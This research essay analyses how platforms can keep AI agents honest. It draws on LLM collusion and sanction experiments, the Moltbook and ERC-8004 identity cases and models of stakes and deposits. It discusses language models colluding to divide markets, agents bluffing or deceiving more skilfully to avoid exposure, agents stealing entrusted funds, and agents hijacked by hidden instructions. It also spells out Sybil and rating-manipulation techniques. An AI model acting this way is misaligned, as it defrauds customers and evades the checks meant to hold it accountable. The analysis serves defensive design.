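Sanctions worked better against collusion than a written ban in an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (*Institutional AI*, 2026). Pairs of language models ran competing companies and decided how much of several goods to produce, so they could collude by dividing the market. In one condition, an automated system looked for evidence of collusion in the public market results and applied sanctions from a published list.

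Severe collusion occurred in half of the 90 runs without governance and in 5.6% of the 90 runs with sanctions. Average collusion on the researchers' severity scale fell from 3.1 to 1.8. Prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reliably reduce it. The system with sanctions also included published rules and a way for offenders to regain good standing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sanctions.

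Agents seem less suited to punishing each other, though the evidence comes from older models. In a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model in a game where four players each decide how much of their 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. In one version, a player could also spend a token to remove three from someone else. This option raises human contributions in the last round by about 12 tokens, but it lowered the models' contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. At three of the six sizes, players who contributed more received more punishment, which gives nobody a reason to contribute.

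In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let seven agents choose in each of 15 rounds between a group that allowed punishments and rewards and one that allowed neither. Agents running Llama 3.3 chose the group with sanctions almost every time and contributed 18.7 of their 20 tokens on average, about as much as people in an earlier study. But they gave far more rewards than punishments, while people punished more often than they rewarded. Agents running o1-mini, an early reasoning model, contributed a quarter of their tokens or less in 69% of cases. Since the agents chose their own groups, the results don't show that sanctions caused the cooperation.

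Wasps police false markers themselves because they can gain rank by testing a rival. There is no evidence in these two games that agents would do so as reliably, so a platform may need to do it.

### When the loss reaches the principal

A deposit avoids much of Hu and colleagues' argument because it can work without changing the agent. If a platform seizes $1,000 after proven misconduct, the principal loses that money whatever happens to the agent's memory. Swapping the model or the prompt does not avoid the loss if the deposit covers everything run under the account. Hu and colleagues concede that large enough deposits could make Sybil attacks uneconomical, but object that this replaces reputation with economic regulation and leaves the agent as changeable as before.

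The objection is fair if the aim is to predict an agent's behaviour from its record. But keeping a marker honest requires only that lying leave the principal worse off. A deposit also gives the principal a reason to guard against unintended misconduct, such as when an outsider hijacks the agent with hidden instructions.

The wasps also suggest that punishment can work without reforming the offender. A paper wasp cannot change her facial pattern after a rival bites her, so she cannot learn to display an honest one. If punishment keeps the badge honest, it does so because bluffers leave fewer offspring. Punishing agents could work similarly, by influencing which ones their principals keep running. Hu and colleagues don't consider this possibility and none of the experiments tested it, so it remains a conjecture.

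Suppose that half of all agents run an honest configuration and half a bluffing one, and that principals move towards whichever earns more. In each period, the ratio of bluffers to honest agents is multiplied by

average earnings of a bluffer / average earnings of an honest agent

An honest agent earns 100 per period. A bluffer earns 10 more, but receivers expose it one time in four. The gain and the chance of exposure match the earlier example, and the 100 is invented.

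| Loss to the principal at each exposure | Average earnings of a bluffer | Share of bluffers after 50 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (a new name) | 108.75 | 98.5% |
| 40 | 100 | 50% |
| 60 | 95 | 7% |

The agents in this calculation don't learn, but bluffing still declines once the loss to the principal is large enough. Principals could also react much faster than natural selection, since they can change a prompt as soon as they see the losses.

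However, principals would favour agents that avoid exposure, whether by being honest or by lying more skilfully. If better deception cut the chance of exposure from 25% to 10% per period, the bluffer's loss of 60 when exposed would average only 6 per period, and bluffing would spread again. The principal also has to identify which configuration caused the loss, which is difficult if it runs many agents and changes them often.

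Hu and colleagues' most serious objection is that losses may not reach a principal. The agents that companies offer today usually have an identifiable operator. But as agents delegate work to other agents, the person at the top may take the blame for conduct they barely control. Some agents may have no principal because other agents created them or their owners abandoned them. Hu and colleagues think agents are moving in this direction and point to some that already control their own digital wallets, but they give no figures on how common these are.

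An agent without a principal can still lose a deposit, and if it pays for its own computing, enough losses will shut it down. Selection could then work against bluffers. But if an agent has lodged no deposit and nobody can trace its principal, being exposed only forces it to take a new name.

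## Moltbook and ERC-8004: agent identities at almost no cost

A principal can run many names from the start, before any of them is exposed, and use some to support the others. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) argued that a large open network can't in general prevent this unless a trusted authority certifies its members. Two systems for AI agents that appeared in early 2026 show how cheap extra identities have become. On Moltbook, a social network, about 17,000 owners held 1.5 million registered agents. On ERC-8004, a public registry of agents, a new rating typically costs between a quarter of a cent and six cents.

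### Why an open network can't count its members

Douceur separates the party that acts from the identities it presents. His model favours the defenders because every message arrives, nobody can block traffic, and no attacker can break standard encryption. But members know each other only through messages. Without an authority, a member can check whether two identities belong to different parties only by testing them or by trusting members it has already accepted.

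The only direct test of whether two identities belong to different parties is to set tasks that one party could not do for both. For example, the challenger picks a random number y and asks each identity for two numbers, x and z, such that a scrambling function applied to x, y and z together gives a binary number ending in n zeros. An identity can find x and z only by trial and error, and each extra zero doubles the expected work, but the challenger can check an answer with one calculation. The challenger could also ask each identity to store a large amount of random data or to reply within a short time.

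These tests measure resources, so an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest member the network admits can present ρ identities. A company with a thousand times the computing power of a laptop can present a thousand identities on a network that admits laptops. Even this limit holds only if the challenger tests everyone at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker can use the same machine to solve puzzles for any number of identities, one after another.

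Relying on other members doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a member accepts any newcomer if q accepted identities vouch for it. Once attackers hold q accepted identities, they can vouch for as many new ones as they like. If members run their tests at different times, a single weak attacker can also present a different identity to each group of q members. With 10,000 honest members and q = 5, it ends up with 2,000 identities, each with five honest vouchers.

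Douceur concludes that a network without an authority would have to meet three conditions:

- All parties have nearly identical resources.
- All members test all identities at the same time.
- Each newcomer needs more vouchers than there are faulty or dishonest parties in the whole system.

He considers these unrealistic for a large network. His argument rules out a guarantee of one identity per participant, but social enforcement may not need that guarantee. The honesty condition only requires that a new identity cost enough to make lying unprofitable, so a test that an attacker can pass at some expense still adds to c.

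Some networks implicitly depend on an authority. Douceur's example is a storage system that identifies computers partly by their internet addresses and so relies on the organisation that allocates them. A change in how computers obtain addresses could remove the protection even if nobody altered the storage system. An explicit authority has to verify that each party registers only once. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for this, and that in practice it takes a manual or in-person check.

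### How extra identities defeat enforcement

A principal with many names can spread its misconduct among them. If a marketplace excludes sellers after three complaints, a seller with one name can draw two complaints without being excluded. A seller with 100 names can draw 200, two per name, even if every complaint is accurate and recorded.

The spare identities can also give the principal's badge good reviews. This raises b and may also lower c, because a newcomer with friendly reviewers can get past the usual probation without serving any real customers.

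Accusing honest bearers weakens enforcement in a different way. The honesty condition assumed that only liars are punished. If honest bearers also suffer the deferred penalty D, with probability e, and nobody can escape it, lying fails to pay only when

(p − e) × D > b

The earlier lie is worth 10, with a one-in-four chance of exposure and a penalty of 100. If receivers never punish honest bearers, a liar expects to lose 25. If false accusations lead receivers to punish honest bearers one time in five, an honest bearer expects to lose 20. Lying then adds only 5 to the expected loss and gains the liar 10.

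Finally, Sybil identities can pose as independent judges. Suppose a platform settles each dispute by a majority vote of three judges, drawn at random from a pool of 100 honest volunteers plus any identities the accused has registered. These figures are hypothetical, but we can use them to calculate the chance that the accused controls a majority.

| Identities the accused adds to the pool | Chance that it controls the majority |
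|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 25 | 10% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 300 | 84% |
| 900 | 97% |

Douceur considered a similar danger. Many networks give the same task to several computers and compare the results, but the comparison is pointless if one party owns all the computers.

### Moltbook

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook in late January 2026 as a forum where AI agents post, comment and vote while people watch. Agents earn a score called karma, which is a conventional marker.

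The cloud security company Wiz examined the site within days. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, its researchers found a database key in the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser. Such keys can be harmless if the database restricts what visitors may read, but Moltbook's database did not, so the researchers could query it like administrators. It held about 1.5 million registered agents, while a separate table listed just over 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents per owner. Nothing limited how fast anyone could register agents, and the site could not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person running a script.

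The average number of agents per owner is unreliable, partly because Wiz's own testing may have inflated it. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reports that Gal Nagli, Wiz's head of threat exposure, had his agent register a million users. The Daily Wire's *Did AI Social Network Moltbook Need Humans After All* puts the number at about 500,000. If the 1.5 million agents included a million test accounts, the other owners averaged about 29 agents each. If they included 500,000, the average was about 59. Either way, one person created a large share of the accounts. Nagli told Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, that he could register a million agents in minutes.

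The number of owners isn't an exact count of people either, since one person may have opened several owner accounts. Some operators may also be missing from the owners table because they never used the token in their agent's record to claim ownership.

The figures also don't show why people registered so many agents. Running 88 agents is a Sybil attack only if others think the agents are independent and somebody exploits that mistake. Curiosity, testing and a wish to look popular could all produce the same ratio. Wiz attributes the lack of safeguards to how new such sites are. It also published a record of an account with 502,223 karma and only 18 followers, which looks odd, but it does not explain where the karma came from.

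A reader of Moltbook therefore couldn't tell whether a hundred approving votes came from a hundred owners or from one. For a time, even a single account's history was unreliable, because the database exposed every agent's login token and anyone with a token could post as that agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes the resulting identities as ambiguous. Wiz reported the problem on 31 January, and the site had fixed the vulnerabilities by the next morning.

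Moltbook had an operator that could have limited registrations, so it isn't an example of Douceur's impossibility result. ERC-8004 is closer, because its designers deliberately left out a gatekeeper. It belongs to what *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls open environments, where agents use public infrastructure with no central governing authority.

### How ERC-8004 works

ERC-8004, also called "Trustless Agents", is a standard for recording information about AI agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. It went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026 and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. It is meant to help an agent decide whether to deal with a stranger, and it works as follows:

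1. **Registration.** An owner uses a wallet, which is an account that anyone can create, to register an agent. The identity registry issues a numbered token for it.
2. **Description.** The owner links the token to a file stored elsewhere, which gives the agent's name, what it does and where to reach its services. The owner may also leave the link empty.
3. **Rating.** Any wallet can rate the agent, except those of its owner and authorised operators. A rating is a number with up to two tags that indicate what it measures, such as uptime. The reviewer may attach evidence of a transaction, but the registry neither requires nor checks it.
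4. **Reading the score.** A user chooses which reviewers and tags to include, and the reputation registry returns the average.

A third registry is supposed to store independent checks of an agent's work, but it was not in use on these blockchains during the period studied.

The token is transferable, so whoever buys a well-rated agent also takes over its record. The standard bans owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can open a second wallet and rate from there. Because fake reviewers could distort a plain average, the specification warns against averaging everyone's ratings and leaves it to outside services to identify trustworthy reviewers.

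Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found that such services had not yet emerged as a general layer. They also showed how easily one rating can change an average, since the registry accepts almost any number, positive or negative. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single new rating of

v = (n + 1) × τ − n × m

moves the average to any target τ. The most-rated agent in their data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring it down to zero.

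Limiting ratings to a scale of 0 to 100 would block that trick but not a Sybil attack. An attacker could halve the same agent's average with about 1,550 ratings of zero. At the median fee on Base, $0.0027 per rating, that would cost about $4.20, plus a small amount to set up wallets if each rating had to come from a different one. The median fee was $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum.

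Agents' earnings were small too. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median had received $0.70 in total, about 259 times the fee for one rating. These figures understate what agents earned, because the researchers discarded every payment they could not assign to a single agent.

### Who registered the agents

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, along with the linked files, fees and related payments. They counted 173,473 registered agents, most of which did not appear to be working. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service. The study's abstract calls these services live, but the classification required only that the file list one, so the share that worked may be lower. Including agents whose services were listed in invalid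 files raises the percentages only to 3.5%, 5.2% and 15.9%.

Many registrations came in bulk. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, nearly half the total, and the largest created 182. The top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the agents on Ethereum and 54.9% on Base.

On BNB Smart Chain, the top 1% of wallets owned only 12.1% of the agents, but two templates account for 85.2% of the agents there with a usable description. One of these templates, for a trading agent, appears in 49,187 registrations, almost all on this blockchain. Either a popular service registered agents for many customers, or a few parties spread their agents over many wallets. Counting wallets can't distinguish these possibilities, because anyone can create many wallets.

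Bulk registration can have innocent reasons. For example, an account associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. An unused registration does no harm by itself, but a principal that expected to lose its current name would find a stock of them useful.

### Flagging the reviewers

A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees, and somebody has to send it. Xiong and colleagues used this to look for reviewers under common control. They identified the wallet that first funded each reviewer, then the wallet that first funded that one, and so on back to the original source. If reviewers shared a source, the researchers grouped them and flagged them as Sybils. They also matched sources across blockchains, so a wallet that funded one reviewer on Ethereum and another on Base linked the two.

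They then removed all ratings by flagged reviewers and recalculated the agents' scores.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.6% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings flagged | 37.3% | 95.7% | 94.7% |
| Rated agents with at least one flagged rating | 26.1% | 75.8% | 96.8% |
| Rated agents left with no rating | 15.5% | 72.3% | 89.4% |
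| Median change in score for affected agents that kept a rating | −7.0 | +10.3 | +9.0 |

On BNB Smart Chain and Base, most rated agents had reviews only from flagged reviewers, so a user who distrusted those reviewers would have had no other reviews to judge the agents by.

The changes in score are harder to interpret. Removing the flagged ratings lowered scores on Ethereum, so those ratings had raised them. It raised scores on the other two blockchains, so praise can't explain most of the flagged ratings there. Some may have been attacks on competitors, and others may have been routine scores that were lower than everyone else's, such as those from a group of 20 reviewers on BNB Smart Chain who gave a 70 in 73.2% of their ratings.

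The study's appendix breaks the results down by type of agent, and its totals differ from those in the main text. The differences are modest for the share of flagged ratings (41.4%, 96.3% and 92.6% in the appendix) and the share of agents left without a rating (15.8%, 77.9% and 86.8%). But the median change on Ethereum is a fall of 11.0 points instead of 7.0, and on Base it is a rise of 0.2 points instead of 9.0. The disappearance of ratings is therefore a much firmer result than the size of any change in score.

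In the appendix, the largest effect on Ethereum is among agents that had a valid file and declared a service. Of the 253 that had ratings, 205 had received some from flagged reviewers. Removing those ratings left 61 of those agents with none and lowered the scores of the other 144 by a median of 15.9 points. Xiong and colleagues infer that attackers concentrate on the agents that customers are most likely to choose. That is plausible, but such agents may also attract more reviews of every kind. On Base, the median score of the corresponding group did not change.

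### How many of the flags are wrong

Two wallets with the same funder may have different owners. Cryptocurrency exchanges send withdrawals to thousands of unrelated customers from the same few wallets, so the rule could place all of those customers in one group. Platforms that set up wallets for their users could cause the same mistake. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts (programs that hold and send money) as funders, but exchanges can also pay from ordinary wallets. In describing their method, they mention no step for removing exchange wallets and give no false-positive rate.

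The ratings that came with evidence give some reason to doubt that the flags pick out fake reviewers. If the flags did, ratings backed by a real transaction should be flagged less often. On Ethereum, all 40 ratings that cited a payment or a task were flagged, compared with 40.6% of the rest. On Base, 92.6% of the 770 ratings that cited a payment were flagged, the same share as among ratings with no evidence.

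Xiong and colleagues conclude that the evidence is worthless because any reviewer can make it up. But they also report that 669 ratings on Base cite a payment code that matches a real settlement on the blockchain. All but 57 of the 770 ratings were flagged, so at least 612 flagged ratings must refer to a real payment. These ratings could come from real customers who share a funder, or from an operator that paid its own agent through many wallets. The records don't show which, because nearly all the payments went through one shared escrow account that hides who received the money.

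However, these ratings are less than 1% of those on Base, and several flagged groups behaved in ways that unrelated customers are unlikely to. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with a common funder gave 90 ratings to three agents, and 88.9% of the scores were 100. The 20 reviewers on BNB Smart Chain wrote 21,863 ratings, 6,295 of them within 24 hours. Whatever their purpose, these ratings don't represent thousands of independent opinions. They make up about three-quarters of all ratings on that blockchain, so the result there would hold even if every other flag were wrong.

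Few reviewers seem to have been paying customers. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent money by the method agents commonly use to pay each other. The others could have used a free service or paid in another way.

The rule also misses some Sybils. It would not group wallets that an attacker funded from different sources, and because it leaves out contracts, it misses wallets funded through one. The clearest case in the study was missed for this second reason. One operator on Base used a contract to fund 80 wallets, each of which gave ten ratings of 100. Seventy-nine of them never made another transaction. At the median fee, the 800 ratings cost about $2.16 in total.

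The evidence indicates that coordinated reviewers wrote most of the ratings on BNB Smart Chain. The same is probably true of Base, though this is less certain without a check on the large groups. The flagged shares are not estimates of how many reviewers were fraudulent. The extent of manipulation is much less clear on Ethereum, where most ratings were not flagged.

### Neither case shows punished agents returning

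Both cases document one party holding many identities, not whitewashing. Wiz compared the number of agents with the number of owners, and Xiong and colleagues traced who had funded the reviewers. Neither followed an agent from a punishment to a new registration. The 80 wallets on Base come closest, because their operator apparently used each one briefly and then dropped it. But nobody had punished the wallets, and they were already out of use by the time anybody could have.

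A researcher could test this directly by using ERC-8004's public records to find agents whose scores dropped sharply and check whether the same owner, payment address or service soon reappeared under a new number. The test would also have to include similar agents whose scores had not dropped, because many owners register one agent after another anyway.

Such a study might find little whitewashing on ERC-8004 even if many agents there were dishonest, because a principal has an easier way to escape a bad score. Xiong and colleagues calculated that a single high rating can lift the median agent's average to 90, which they treat as the threshold for trust. After a bad rating, a principal can therefore keep the agent's name, open another wallet and post a high rating that outweighs the bad one, all for less than six cents.

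## Registration fees and deposits for agents

If a principal can outweigh a bad rating for less than six cents, ratings alone won't deter it. An operator can also charge a registration fee or require a deposit. The charge needed depends on how much an agent can steal, and a well-rated agent can steal more because customers trust it with more. *Tempting the Agent*, by Federico Gatta, Manuel Naviglio and Francesco Tarantelli, models this problem.

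### More to lose and more to steal

An agent in the model has a reputation level F, which is its average rating, and a record maturity M, which measures how much recent evidence supports that rating. Both run from 0 to 1. Together they determine v(F, M), the volume of business customers give the agent in one period. An agent gets no business if it has a perfect rating but no record, or a long record of terrible ratings. The longer the record, the more business a given improvement in the rating adds.

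In each period, the agent either works honestly for a fee or steals part of what customers have entrusted to it and starts again from a worse position. The values below are illustrative and do not describe any real market.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Share of the volume that a cheat can take | 0.30 |
| f | Share of the volume that an honest agent earns as its fee | 0.05 |
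| κR | Direct cost of getting back into business after cheating | 5 |
| κS | Stake that the cheat loses, as a share of the volume | 0 at first |
| a | Cost of holding the stake for one period, as a share of the stake | 0.02 |

When volume rises from 10 to 100, income from honest work rises from 0.5 to 5 per period, and the gain from a theft rises from 3 to 30. A better reputation therefore gives the agent more future income to protect, but also more to steal now. Whether it makes the agent more honest depends on which of the two grows faster.

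### The one-period threshold

The simplest case is an agent that cares only about the current period. Leaving aside the effort that good work takes, honesty earns it the fee minus the cost of holding the stake:

f × v − a × κS × v

Cheating earns it the stolen share, minus the lost stake and the restart cost:

(θ − κS) × v − κR

Subtracting the first from the second shows that cheating pays more when

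(θ − f − κS × (1 − a)) × v > κR

Without a stake, this becomes 0.25 × v > 5, so cheating pays at once when the volume exceeds 20. At a volume of 100, a cheating agent earns 25 after paying to restart, while an honest agent earns 5. The operator can remove the difference by raising the restart cost from 5 to 25, or by keeping it at 5 and requiring a stake of 0.20/0.98, or about 20%, of the volume.

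| Volume | Restart cost needed without a stake | Stake needed with a restart cost of 5 | Cost of holding that stake per period | Honest fee income per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 7.7 (15%) | 0.15 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 25 | 20.4 (20%) | 0.41 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 250 (25%) | 5 | 50 |

Cheating becomes profitable at a lower volume when honest work takes effort. If that effort is worth 1 unit per period, cheating is profitable above a volume of 16.

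### Keeping a damaged name

In this model, taking a new name can leave an agent worse off than keeping its old one, unlike in the earlier cases, where a new name was a way to escape punishment. An agent that restarts loses its whole record, while one that keeps its name may lose very little.

In their numerical work, Gatta and colleagues set the volume at √(F × M), so an agent with F and M both at 0.9 has a volume of 0.90. If the agent steals, assume that customers record a rating of zero, which counts for 10% of the new average. An agent that keeps its name then sees its rating drop to 0.81, but it also keeps its long record, so its volume falls only to about 0.86. If it instead restarts with F and M at 0.01, its volume falls to 0.01.

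An established agent would therefore rather keep its damaged name than restart under a new one. Gatta and colleagues prove that, for a given value of future reputation, cheating is at least as attractive to such an agent when it can keep its name as when it must restart. An operator that responds to a theft only by letting the average rating fall thus punishes its best-known agents very lightly, and should also exclude the old name.

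A young agent has little record to lose, so exclusion hardly hurts it if a new name is cheap.

### How future income changes the answer

An agent that plans ahead also counts the fees it would lose by cheating. Let β be the weight it gives to the next period's income relative to this period's. Gatta and colleagues note that β is closer to 1 when customers arrive more often.

The model has a simple solution if reputations barely change from one period to the next. An honest agent then earns f × v in every period, which has a present value of f × v / (1 − β). With β = 0.9, this is half of the volume, more than the 30% that an agent could take by cheating. With β = 0.7, it is a sixth of the volume, which is less than 30%. Because a better reputation brings more volume, it widens the advantage of honesty when β = 0.9 and of cheating when β = 0.7.

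Suppose that a restarted agent attracts a volume v₀ of 1 and works honestly from then on. Without a stake, cheating and honesty are worth the same when

v = ((1 − β) × κR − β × f × v₀) / (θ × (1 − β) − f)

The other values are those of the earlier example.

| Weight on the next period's income (β) | Cheating pays above a volume of |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 25 |
| 0.7 | 37 |
| 0.8 | 96 |
| 0.9 | No volume is high enough |

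These figures make honesty look too easy to maintain, because the restarted agent stays at a volume of 1 forever. Suppose instead that with β = 0.9 a cheat earns nothing for a while and then returns to a volume of 100. Staying honest is worth 50, while cheating is worth 51.6 if the cheat is back at full volume six periods after the theft and 48.9 if it takes seven. So even a patient agent may cheat if customers trust new names quickly.

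Gatta and colleagues also solved the model numerically, with different values. A cheat could take 70% of the volume, the honest fee was 6%, and restarting cost 0.05 on a scale where the largest possible volume was 1. They calculated whether an agent would do better by cheating at each point on a grid of 300 reputation levels by 300 maturity levels. The share of points where cheating was better generally fell as the stake rose. It was also smaller when agents gave more weight to future income, and generally when cheats had to restart instead of keeping their names.

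In one set of runs, reputations changed very slowly, β was 0.9 and holding the stake cost 3% of its value per period. Without a stake, the temptation to cheat rose with reputation, and a large enough stake eliminated cheating. Gatta and colleagues graph these results, but their formula for the limiting case where reputations don't change gives approximate figures. Cheating is profitable in about 48% of positions without a stake, and in none once the stake reaches about 8% of the volume. When reputations changed faster, the formula became less accurate, and a better reputation increased temptation in some positions and reduced it in others.

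Stakes also affect agents that never cheat. Gatta and colleagues prove that raising the stake never makes such an agent work harder and may make it work less. The agent must stake more to handle more business, so it gains less from improving its rating to win that business. They therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating.

The cost of holding a stake depends partly on what else the agent could do with the money, so an operator can lower that cost by paying a return on the stake. Olas, a system in which users stake tokens to support agents, pays rewards based on an agent's activity and performance. If holding the stake cost more than the fee, honest work would lose money. Gatta and colleagues suggest that an excessive stake could then increase cheating, but they leave that case for future work.

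### Fee, deposit or slow start

A flat fee works best against someone who wants many names for small frauds, and badly against one large theft. In the example, deterring a theft at a volume of 100 requires raising the restart cost by 20 units. If the operator charges this as a registration fee, honest newcomers pay it too. A newcomer with a volume of 1 earns 0.05 per period, so it needs 400 periods to earn the fee back.

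A deposit scaled to volume avoids most of this burden. The newcomer with a volume of 1 needs no stake because it could steal so little. At a volume of 100, an honest agent must deposit 20.4 units, which it gets back when it leaves. Holding the deposit costs it 0.41 per period, about 8% of its fee income, and this would take about 49 periods to add up to 20. However, the agent must have the full deposit available while earning only 5 per period, so the requirement favours agents whose owners already have money.

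A deposit deters theft only if it covers everything the agent could steal at once, so the operator also has to know how much business the agent is handling. An agent might stake enough for its jobs on one marketplace while taking payments on three others, or accept a sudden rush of work before anyone adjusts its stake.

Making new names earn trust slowly requires neither capital nor proof of misconduct. It mainly deters agents that want to stay in business, because an agent planning a single theft doesn't care how long its next name would take to earn trust. Honest newcomers face the same delay as returning cheats. In the example with β = 0.9, seven periods without business would reduce the value of entering the market from 50 to about 24. The delay resembles the dues that newcomers owe in the cheap pseudonyms game.

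Friedman and Resnick found that no single entry fee suits both rich and poor players, because the rich barely notice it. This is less of a problem when attackers cheat for money, since a theft that brings in 30 and costs 40 is a loss however rich the thief is. Wealth matters more when an attacker has another aim, such as ruining a competitor, because it may accept the fee or lost stake as the price of doing so.

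A rich attacker can also register many names, but dividing the business among them doesn't help it steal. If stakes are proportional to volume, the total stake is the same for one name or a hundred, and the attacker pays the restart cost for each name it cheats with. In the example, cheating is profitable with one name at a volume of 100 but only breaks even with five names at a volume of 20 each.

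Slow rebuilding is the hardest of the three to get around with money after a theft, but an attacker can prepare for it by registering spare names months in advance and letting them age, or by buying an established name, as ERC-8004 allows. It therefore helps if standing depends on real work for independent customers as well as the registration's age.

### What operators charge

The marketplace nullpath, where agents sell services to people and other agents, charges $0.10 to register an agent. nullpath's undated *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the fee as mostly spam prevention. Agents pay it once, in the digital currency USDC, according to nullpath's *Agents API*, also undated.

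Such a fee has little effect on dishonest agents. If receivers expose one lie in four and a liar loses only the price of a new name, a 10-cent fee deters only lies worth less than 2.5 cents. To prevent Sybil attacks, nullpath also limits each wallet to one agent, but it tells owners who need several agents to use separate wallets. An owner could therefore register 100 agents for $10 in fees.

nullpath's hold on earnings probably does more. It keeps a new agent's pay for 24 hours, so that a client can dispute the work before the agent gets the money. This works like a deposit that the agent doesn't have to raise in advance. Once an agent has completed ten jobs and has a reputation score of at least 60, nullpath pays it immediately, provided that clients dispute fewer than 10% of its jobs. At a dispute rate of 10% or more, the hold lasts seven days.

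But the hold ends just as the agent's reputation starts to attract more business. *Tempting the Agent* suggests that protection may matter most at that point. The listed conditions also count jobs regardless of their value. nullpath allows prices from $0.0001 to $10,000 and lets agents change their listings, so an agent could complete ten cheap jobs honestly and then sell something expensive.

Another agent marketplace, Abba Baba, offers new agents 20 trust points for a $1 donation. The company's *The 1,000 Agent Problem* (2026) argues that 10,000 fake agents would cost $10,000, making the attack uneconomical. But the attack loses money only if each fake agent brings in less than $1 on average. If an agent with 20 points can steal $50 once, the donation is a minor expense.

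Abba Baba also lets agents raise their trust scores by staking money, which they can lose after a dispute. It reasons that an attacker with limited capital could place only a small stake on each of 1,000 accounts. This is a sensible defence against crowds of fake agents, but it is less useful against an attacker that puts all its money behind one convincing account, because a larger stake also makes customers trust the account with more.

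XPR Agents, a registry on a blockchain with no transaction fees, uses a refundable deposit. According to its guide for agents, *Trustless AI Agent Registry*, a person with a verified identity can claim responsibility for an agent by paying the deposit, which is 100 XPR (the network's currency) in the guide's example. The payer gets it back when the owner gives up the agent. As described, the refund does not depend on how the agent behaved, so the deposit costs a dishonest owner little more than an honest one.

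XPR Agents also calculates a trust score out of 100. An agent gains one point for every 500 XPR staked, up to 20 points, and one for each month since registration, up to 10. Staking more than 10,000 XPR earns no further points, however much business the agent handles. An attacker can build up monthly points on spare names by registering them early.

Some proposals for human social networks would keep payment separate from standing. Users would spend a token to get attention for their posts. They would also have a stake in the community's decisions, which they could not buy or sell and could lose by breaking its rules. A rich newcomer could therefore pay for attention but not for influence. An agent registry could similarly hold deposits as security against theft without awarding trust points for them.

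Operators could also vary the fee with demand. According to Taostats' *Subnet Registration*, Bittensor, a blockchain network made up of smaller networks called subnets, charges more for a new subnet when registrations become more frequent, and the price falls again over time. A similar fee for agents would make a sudden wave of fake registrations expensive without a high permanent fee. But honest newcomers who arrived during the wave would also pay the higher price, and a patient attacker could spread its registrations over several months.

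Blockchain fees can add to the entry cost, but an attacker can avoid some of them. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements showing that creating a simple programmable account on Ethereum uses about 18 times as much computation as an ordinary transfer. An attacker that doesn't need the extra features can use an ordinary account instead. The amount agents have to pay may also change as standards develop, since Xia and colleagues found that only two of 13 Ethereum standards written directly for AI agents were final.

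A proposal listed by the IETF (2026), which develops internet standards, would require agents with no human or organisation behind them to pay before they could register themselves and become eligible to earn money. Entry would therefore cost money even when nobody can trace a principal. But the payment is not a deposit, so an agent that has paid it has none of it left to lose by cheating.

### Stakes need proof

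Gatta and colleagues assume that every cheat loses its stake. In practice, somebody has to prove the misconduct, and may fail or blame an honest agent. Let p be the chance that a theft is proven, and e the chance that an honest agent wrongly loses its stake in a given period. If a cheat pays the restart cost only when the theft is proven, the stake needed in the one-period example is

((θ − f) × v − p × κR) / (p × (1 − a) − e)

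This extension is not part of the model. The table gives the results at a volume of 100, where honest work earns a fee of 5 per period.

| Chance that a theft is proven | Chance of wrongful slashing | Stake needed | Expected cost of the stake to an honest agent per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20.4 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0% | 45.9 | 0.9 |
| 25% | 0% | 96.9 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 2% | 105.6 | 4.2 |

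If the operator can prove only one theft in four, the stake must be nearly as large as the volume. A 2% chance of wrongful slashing then raises an honest agent's expected cost from 1.9 to 4.2, leaving it with less than a fifth of its fee. Many honest agents would probably leave, even though the stake would still deter cheating.

*AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, also bases stakes on the chance of detection. It divides the value at risk by both the chance of detection and the share of the stake that would be seized, then recommends tripling the result in case the estimated chance of detection is wrong. One calculation gives a stake of $376,259 for a single high-risk task. The agent gets the stake back if it completes the task, but holding even a $324,000 stake would cost it about $89 a day, which implies a cost of capital of about 10% a year.

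*AgentCity* acknowledges that only agents with cheap capital could sensibly take such work. It suggests that small agents pool their money and share any losses. Pooling would let more agents take part but weaken the deterrent. If ten agents contributed equally to a pool and one cheated, the cheat would lose only a tenth of the seized stake unless the others made it pay the rest. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), another proposal for agent economies, leaves to future research the problem of setting penalties that deter misconduct without driving out honest agents.

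Some kinds of misconduct are much easier to prove than others. A public ledger can show that an agent failed to make a payment, but somebody has to judge whether a false statement in its report was a lie or a mistake. nullpath keeps the agent's output, the time the job took and a digital fingerprint of the client's input, and gives the agent 48 hours to respond to a complaint. If nobody resolves the dispute within seven days, the agent wins. This protects honest agents from clients who complain and then disappear, but it also lets a cheating agent keep the money if the dispute isn't resolved in time.

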